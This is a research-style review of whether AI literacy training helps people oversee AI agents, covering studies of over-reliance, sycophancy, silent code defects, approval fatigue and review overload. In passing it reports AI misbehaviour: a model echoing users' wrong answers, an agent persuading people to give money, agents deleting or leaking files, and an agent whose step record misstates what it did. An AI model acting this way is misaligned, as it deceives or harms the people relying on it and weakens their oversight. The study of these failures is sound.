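Most of these trials count only the fakes that people fall for, not the genuine emails they come to distrust. A lower click rate can therefore mean better judgement or just more suspicion. Experiments on AI literacy try to separate the two, but the distinction matters less with email because false alarms are easy to handle. During the 15-month trial, staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, and about half were harmless. Software sorted most of them, so the IT department had to handle only one or two a day.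 False alarms would matter more in an accounts team, where holding back that many sound payments would soon lead suppliers to complain.

A phishing email also usually contains a clue that an alert reader can see, such as an odd sender address. A duplicate invoice may look perfect, and the clerk can discover the problem only by finding the payment from three weeks ago. A reminder to be careful won't help much unless the clerk also knows where to look and has time to check.

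## What AI literacy courses change in people's judgement

An AI literacy course can lead staff to catch more of an agent's mistakes either by making them more suspicious of everything the agent does or by making them better at telling its wrong actions from its right ones. Unlike most phishing trials, experiments on AI literacy can often separate these effects, because they also record how often people reject good advice.

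*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. People may miss a cue because the screen is badly designed or time is short, or because they lack attention, motivation or training. A course can help with the lack of training, and perhaps a little with attention and motivation.

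### Suspicion and sensitivity

Suppose every payment arouses some suspicion in the clerk who reviews it. Wrong payments arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap a lot, since a sound payment to a new supplier can look odd and a duplicate invoice can look perfect. The clerk objects when their suspicion passes a certain level, which psychologists call the response criterion. A clerk with a lower criterion catches more wrong payments but also stops more sound ones. Sensitivity is how well the clerk tells wrong payments from sound ones, regardless of where their criterion is set.

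Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), from the hit rate (the share of wrong payments that the clerk flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound payments the clerk flags).

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. A clerk who flags 40% of wrong payments and 10% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. Someone who flags both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero, even if they flag many payments.

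The table shows what two invented courses could do for this clerk in a week with 1,000 payments, ten of them wrong.

| | Wrong payments flagged | Sound payments flagged | d′ | Wrong payments caught | Sound payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 4 | 99 |
| After a course of warnings | 55% | 18% | 1.04 | 5.5 | 178 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 6 | 99 |

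After the course of warnings, the clerk catches an average of 1.5 more wrong payments a week but also stops about 79 more sound ones, or 53 for each extra wrong payment caught. The clerk's d′ has hardly changed, so the clerk is no better at recognising a wrong payment and has only lowered the criterion for stopping one. An employer who counts only the wrong payments caught would still consider the course a success. After the other course, the clerk catches two more wrong payments a week without stopping any more sound ones.

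More suspicion can still be worthwhile. If it takes five minutes to clear a flagged payment, 79 extra flags take less than seven hours a week. If the average wrong payment costs the company €2,000, catching 1.5 more saves €3,000. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* similarly argues that software that checks pills should flag too much rather than too little, because a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug. But a manager could probably get much the same result without a course, by telling the clerk to flag anything doubtful.

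Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether judgement has improved. The clerk makes the right decision on 89.5% of payments before the course of warnings and 81.7% after it, while a clerk who approves everything is right on 99%. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explain that people with an AI adviser can become more accurate either by following good advice more often or by getting better at telling good advice from bad. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system's help. Some could see whether its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed. People followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, although it was right 75% of the time either way. The experiment changed the display and didn't test a lesson, but a course that made people more comfortable with AI could have the same effect.

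Sensitivity usually improves when people get better information or learn where to look, as when a clerk learns to search for earlier payments of the same amount. A clerk who only became more suspicious would catch a duplicate invoice that looks perfect only by also stopping many good invoices.

### Lessons that mainly made people suspicious

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent an average of about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then worked through eight maths puzzles and decided whether to use ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Four of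 the recommendations were wrong.

| | Students who read the lesson | Students who read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in correct recommendations was statistically significant, but the difference in wrong ones could easily be due to chance. If rejecting a recommendation counts as raising a flag, these averages give a d′ of about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. The estimate is rough, with only 36 students, but it doesn't suggest that the lesson improved their judgement.

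The simplest explanation is still that the lesson made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because general suspicion should also have made students reject more of its wrong answers. Students did reject about 7 percentage points more of them, though the experiment was too small to tell whether that was a real change. Students who took longer over a recommendation were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that advising people to slow down makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

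The wrong answers were fairly obvious. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion. Current models make far fewer errors this obvious, so people who supervise them get fewer easy clues. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. That makes sense for a study of what the text can teach, but an employer's mandatory course would also include staff who rush through it.

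Being told to distrust an AI system does not seem to help either. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people simulated AI advice on classifying images and lowered its quality partway through. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. The sceptical instructions did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by the researchers' own centre, TRR 318 in Paderborn. The study tested an instruction, which is much less than a course, but many courses include a similar one.

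A longer and more engaging lesson changed what people did, though perhaps not how well they discriminated between requests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had American adults spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers, and picked the reply that would earn the higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to an AI agent that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel. No real money changed hands.

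The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, so the training made people resist the charity as well as the swindler. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this resistance may not distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, but they also see some signs of discernment. Among people who gave money, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). However, these groups are small, and because they exclude everyone who refused to give, the training affected who was in them.

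A clerk with this kind of resistance would be less likely to release money to a fraudster when a payments agent urges them to hurry. They might also be slower to pay when the agent correctly reports that a supplier is about to cut off deliveries.

### Signs of better judgement

The best evidence that a course can do more than raise suspicion comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the prompt if the answer fell short. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

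| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Sensitivity to prompt quality (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils became choosier mostly about the bad material. Their sensitivity (d′) was nearly twice that of the other pupils, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their general readiness to accept prompts, which was measured separately, did not clearly change. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also matched the quality of the prompt more closely. This comparison covers only problems where the pupil had accepted the suggested prompt, so it may partly reflect which prompts each group accepted.

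The clearest change was in what pupils did about a poor answer. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. It also made unnecessary suspicion less harmful. When untrained pupils rejected a good prompt, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they accepted one, because what they wrote instead was often worse. Trained pupils' scores showed no such drop. Similarly, a clerk who stops a sound payment does much less harm if they know how to check it and can release it ten minutes later.

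The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the less diligent ones, the results look better than they should. The d′ score here measures how well pupils told good prompts from bad ones, not how well they spotted wrong answers.

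A few other short lessons have had good results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice, which means that sensitivity rose. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that the AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Telling people when to be careful in this way is much more specific than telling them that AI can be wrong. The equivalent for the accounts team would be a warning that the payments agent does badly on invoices in a new format.

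People can also learn which questions not to ask an AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but no less willing to ask safer ones. They were distinguishing between situations rather than between right and wrong answers, and the result concerns what they intended to do. An office could use the same kind of lesson to teach staff which payments should never go to an agent.

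### Training people to question the system

Some courses teach people to get better answers out of an AI system, which could improve the final decision even if people's own judgement stays the same. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested such training against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their value in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with the model GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

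All 60 participants first watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. A randomly chosen 32 then learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence, while the other 28 got general tips on writing clear prompts. The first group's training cut the odds that the model would copy a person's wrong items into the same positions in its own ranking to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But the model repeated people's wrong items about as often as before, and the first group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

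The training improved part of the advice without improving the decision. Both groups saw the literacy video, so the experiment tests only the effect of the extra lesson, not of the video. The group given the extra lesson had also started with a model that copied their order more closely, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure sensitivity.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a checking procedure instead of a course. They gave 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise, with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. All participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct, which is also the main message of many AI literacy courses. Half of them had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate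 when the model was wrong, but not overall.

If people get better at judging a model's wrong answers, a smaller drop in their accuracy on its correct answers can easily cancel the gain in overall accuracy. When the model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a drop one-third as large as the gain is enough. With the payments agent, which is right 99 times in 100, a drop one ninety-ninth as large would be enough if all mistakes were equally serious. In practice they aren't, so a company needs to know both accuracy rates, not just the total.

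### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The lessons so far lasted between a few minutes and two hours. A group in Pakistan gave doctors 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, and then tested the doctors in two randomised trials.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial with faulty advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 AI-trained doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the doctors and left the recommendations for the other 22 unaltered. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in NEJM Clinician.

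| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the cases contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The doctors also did not have to look at the advice. The errors still misled people who had spent 20 hours learning about language models, more than 13 times as long as the accounts team's 90-minute course.

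But the trial does not show that the training failed. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, specified that all doctors would complete the training first and that only the advice would vary at random. Without the training, the doctors who received faulty advice might have lost 14 points, or 30. Measuring the training's effect would require another group that received the faulty advice without the training. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge on 72 doctors, all of whom had also had AI training.

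The other trial tested whether doctors trained to use large language models benefit from a model that gives unaltered answers. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors diagnosed up to six patients each, using the usual reference sources either with or without GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per patient. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which the university says appeared in Nature Health.

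That large gain shows what a clerk could lose by becoming suspicious of everything. Yet the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so on average they would have done better to copy its answers. The doctors did beat the model in 31% of cases, which lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi says involved warning signs and context that it seemed to have missed.

Together, the two trials suggest that doctors with this training followed the model too readily when it was wrong and not readily enough when it was right. Making doctors more or less suspicious of the model in general can't fix both problems, because it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. They would have to get better at recognising which answers to trust. The comparison is rough, since the trials had different participants and the errors in one were artificial.

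LUMS concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential. The trial can't show whether this is true, because both groups had the training. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors who had not taken this course. They scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training could explain why the model helped so much more in Pakistan, but the doctors there also had much more to gain from one, with or without a course, because they scored far lower without it (43% against 74%).

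### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

People who know more about AI might check its work more carefully, or they might check it less because they trust themselves to notice any error. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated the most. In many other tasks, the least skilled people overrate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect.

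This does not show that a course would make anyone overconfident. Nobody had assigned people to different levels of AI literacy, and people who think highly of themselves may rate both their AI skills and their answers highly. The experiments with lessons offer little sign of overconfidence. Puppart and Aru's students were slightly less confident in their answers after the lesson, though the difference could be due to chance. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, trust in AI fell about as much after the role-play as after the history video.

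The Estonian lesson made students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. They did not feel better informed about its limitations, although much of the text covered those limitations. The lesson would have scored well on two of its three aims in an end-of-course survey.

Checking can also produce false confidence. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. A clerk who looks up a supplier's website and finds the company's name and logo may feel they have verified the payment, though the website cannot confirm the bank account.

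Other studies link knowledge of AI to better use of it. Puppart and Aru cite Horowitz and Kahn, who found that people with more background knowledge tended to rely on AI less when they shouldn't and more when they should. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI system recommended as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This second result is ambiguous, because the clinicians more familiar with machine learning may have been better at recognising the system's mistakes or just more suspicious of it.

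High scores on an AI literacy questionnaire don't seem to predict good decisions. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their knowledge and views of AI did not correlate with their scores on the science problems (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match). The role-play raised people's literacy scores, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, so the rise in literacy did not account for their resistance. An employer who uses a questionnaire to choose which clerk oversees the payments agent may therefore pick the most confident clerk rather than the one who is best at checking the agent's work.

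## How people oversee AI agents and where they miss errors

Most experiments on AI literacy ask people to judge one answer or piece of advice at a time, but someone who oversees an agent usually gets finished work, often after dozens of steps they did not watch. Studies of people who oversee agents show what a course would have to change.

### Feeling careful, checking and finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is the checking that an observer can see, such as reading code, running a test or asking the agent a question. Effective oversight means finding the fault and fixing it. For example, an agent might prepare a payment for an invoice that the company already paid three weeks ago.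 A clerk who feels sure they have checked the payment properly has perceived oversight, and one who opens the invoice and scrolls through it also shows behavioural oversight. Oversight is effective only if the clerk discovers the earlier payment and stops the new one.

The researchers had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, meaning a fault that triggers no error message or failed check. Participants had to pass the checks before handing over their code, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not prove that the code met every requirement.

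In one accounting-like task, the agent had to add up each customer's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed the fault. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

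Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was slightly more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend longer on their tasks or run more tests than others.

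Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone on the repair, so this doesn't show that slowing down would have helped. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by counting clicks could therefore easily overrate the busiest staff. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

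### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing over faulty code. The table groups the 43 missed defects by where the checking failed and adds a comparable invented example for the accounts team.

| What the participant did | Missed defects | In the accounts team |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | The clerk approves because the screen shows no warning |
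| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | The clerk rereads the invoice and the total |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 | The clerk verifies the bank details of a duplicate invoice |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | The clerk opens the payment history and overlooks the earlier payment |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | The clerk spots the duplicate but cancels the wrong payment |

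In 37 of the 43 cases, participants had already done more than the required checks, so telling them to check the agent's work would have added little. More than half of the misses came from checks too general to reveal the fault. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or handle unusual cases, without working out what might go wrong. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect.

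Participants were about as likely to make extra checks in the second round as in the first (91% against 92%), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They also seemed to choose more relevant tests, though that difference could be due to chance.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. This feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant got it, so there is no comparison group without it. More practice with the tasks and the agent may also have helped. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. This reaction makes sense in an experiment where a third of the tasks contain a silent defect, but it may not last in a job where 99% of payments are fine.

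The percentages also depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the refund task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times. The tasks were short and nothing was at stake, and one participant said they put in less effort for that reason. People might be more careful with real money, but they would also have other work to do.

The instructions told participants that passing the checks proved little, yet one explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." This is the most discouraging result for AI literacy courses, because participants already knew the courses' main lesson.

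### Subject skill and experience with agents

People who rated themselves better at Python caught more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents was not clearly linked to success, although a sample of 36 could miss a modest link. The less skilled programmers were no less confident than the others.

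A much larger dataset also suggests that subject knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

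Expertise here means knowing the subject, which doesn't have to include programming. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules to apply and catches the unusual case it gets wrong at the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, and people in other jobs succeeded 29% of the time.

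But the method itself produces part of the link between expertise and success. Models judged both from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. The success rates also include sessions with no fault to catch. Still, the data give reason to doubt that a general AI course could replace experience with invoices.

People who lack subject knowledge often rely on trust. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code looked legitimate. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and became more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the output is correct, but two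 agents can make the same mistake, especially if the prompt leaves out information they both need.

Several of these developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries and output for anything odd. These shortcuts are often a reasonable way to save time, but they are riskier when a fault doesn't look odd. One developer reported reading and approving every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

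### Reasonable-looking work and incomplete displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a record of its steps.

In one study, participants used an AI agent to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record, which listed three items added to a food order, but the basket contained only two.

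Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An accounts agent could likewise follow a reasonable process, matching an invoice to a supplier, finding the order and sending the money, but pick the wrong supplier.

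The researchers then built a display around the checklist and tested it on 12 new people, with half of the agent's answers wrong. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference far too small to mean much with so few people. They identified errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect this was partly because the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. The display seems to have improved participants' perception of their oversight more than the oversight itself.

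Sometimes the information an overseer needs isn't on the screen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of cases where agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They point out that a request for approval shows the command the agent wants to run but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a command that builds a program can look harmless while a malicious component in the program copies a secret key. An overseer could read such a request carefully and still approve it, though we can't tell from public reports how often this happens.

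### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent can also narrow what people notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on websites with 16 manipulative designs (dark patterns). Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip. The table shows how often they avoided four of these designs.

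| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful options selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Important information buried where few people look | 20% | 33% |
| Compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved results for 14 of the 16 designs, but their figures show an improvement for ten, no change for four and a decline for two. Across all 16, the average avoidance rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent. The higher rate is partly due to the agent, Operator, which the researchers had chosen because it avoided the most tricks of the six agents they tested.

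Participants also avoided tricks by rejecting the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, so they didn't have to recognise the trick itself. They had a low response criterion, meaning they needed little evidence of a problem to reject a task. Over a full day's work, this would also stop a lot of sound actions.

Supervising an agent seems to have made people slightly less aware of manipulation. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its actions on the screen, and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. A clerk who looks only at the supplier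 the agent selected could overlook another supplier with almost the same name.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks for permission before each action gives its overseer many chances to stop a mistake. But too many requests can cause approval fatigue, in which the overseer stops reading them.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Even a perfect clerk would approve 99% of the payments agent's requests. But about 62% of users have also reduced the number of requests they see, by turning off permission checks for a session or telling the agent not to ask again about certain commands.

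The same announcement describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and at some point replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

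Anthropic published these results to promote a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review such requests badly. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline during a session could also be partly due to differences between testers, if those who saw 50 requests worked faster or less carefully than the rest. Still, the detection rate was only 17% early in a session, which suggests that fatigue was not the only problem.

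People seem to pay more attention to requests that are less frequent and more important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though this gap may not be due only to closer attention, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In the study of manipulative websites, participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked them to confirm an action such as an order.

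The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

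That interpretation is plausible, and this could be an efficient way to work. But interruptions measure how people behave when overseeing an agent, and the figures don't show whether experienced users catch more faults. Someone who lets the agent run without asking permission has more reason to interrupt it, because they can't stop it by refusing a request. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well.

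### How quickly attention fades

When an AI system has worked well for a long time, checking it can seem pointless. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked a system's work at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

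In the programming experiment, this renewed care may have faded after a single success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

But the drop to 1 in 11 (9%) is weak evidence about how fast attention fades. It comes from only six people, and it is too large for relaxation to be the whole explanation. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if a failure had made people alert and the alertness had then worn off, their success rate should have fallen back to around 39%. Overall, seeing a visible failure earlier in the round made no clear difference to the success rate.

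If alertness does fade this quickly, a clerk on the accounts team who became more careful after catching a duplicate payment would relax again long before the next wrong one, because an average of 99 sound payments come in between. This alertness could fade within an afternoon, whereas the benefits of security training seem to fade over months.

### More work than people can review

Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting.

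| Measure | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had time for only a fixed amount of real review and to have approved the rest without it, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting.

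The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra output did not cause an obvious drop in quality. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. But a company reverses a change only if someone notices a problem with it, so this measure misses defects that nobody has found. The data also come from a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

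Other research suggests the pressure is common in software development. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI had increased the amount of code to review, which could lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI review tools did not find it easier to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use.

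Reviewing an agent's work can take longer than its volume would lead people to expect. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found code harder to understand when they had not written it. After asking the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

If a proper check takes the accounts team five minutes, checking 1,000 payments a week takes about 83 hours, which is more than two full-time clerks can do. If the company sets aside only 20 hours, the clerks have an average of 72 seconds for each payment, however well they are trained.

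### Which failures could a short course reach?

The studies point to five main reasons why people miss an agent's errors, and these reasons often overlap. For example, someone who makes only a general check may not know how the agent fails, may be unable to think of a better test, or may be in a hurry. None of the studies measured how many missed errors each reason accounts for.

| Cause | Example | What a short course could do |
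|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge about the agent | People treat passing tests or a reasonable plan as proof | Teach how this agent fails and what its checks leave out |
| Lack of subject skill | Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, advanced programmers 57% | Teach a few specific tests, but not years of experience |
| Fading attention | Testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session | Raise alertness for a while |
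| Poor displays | An approval request shows a command but not its effects | Tell staff where else to look |
| Lack of time | The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled | Almost nothing |

A general warning is unlikely to be enough, even though lack of knowledge is the most obvious problem for a course to address. The programmers had already heard that passing checks proved little. One interviewee knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

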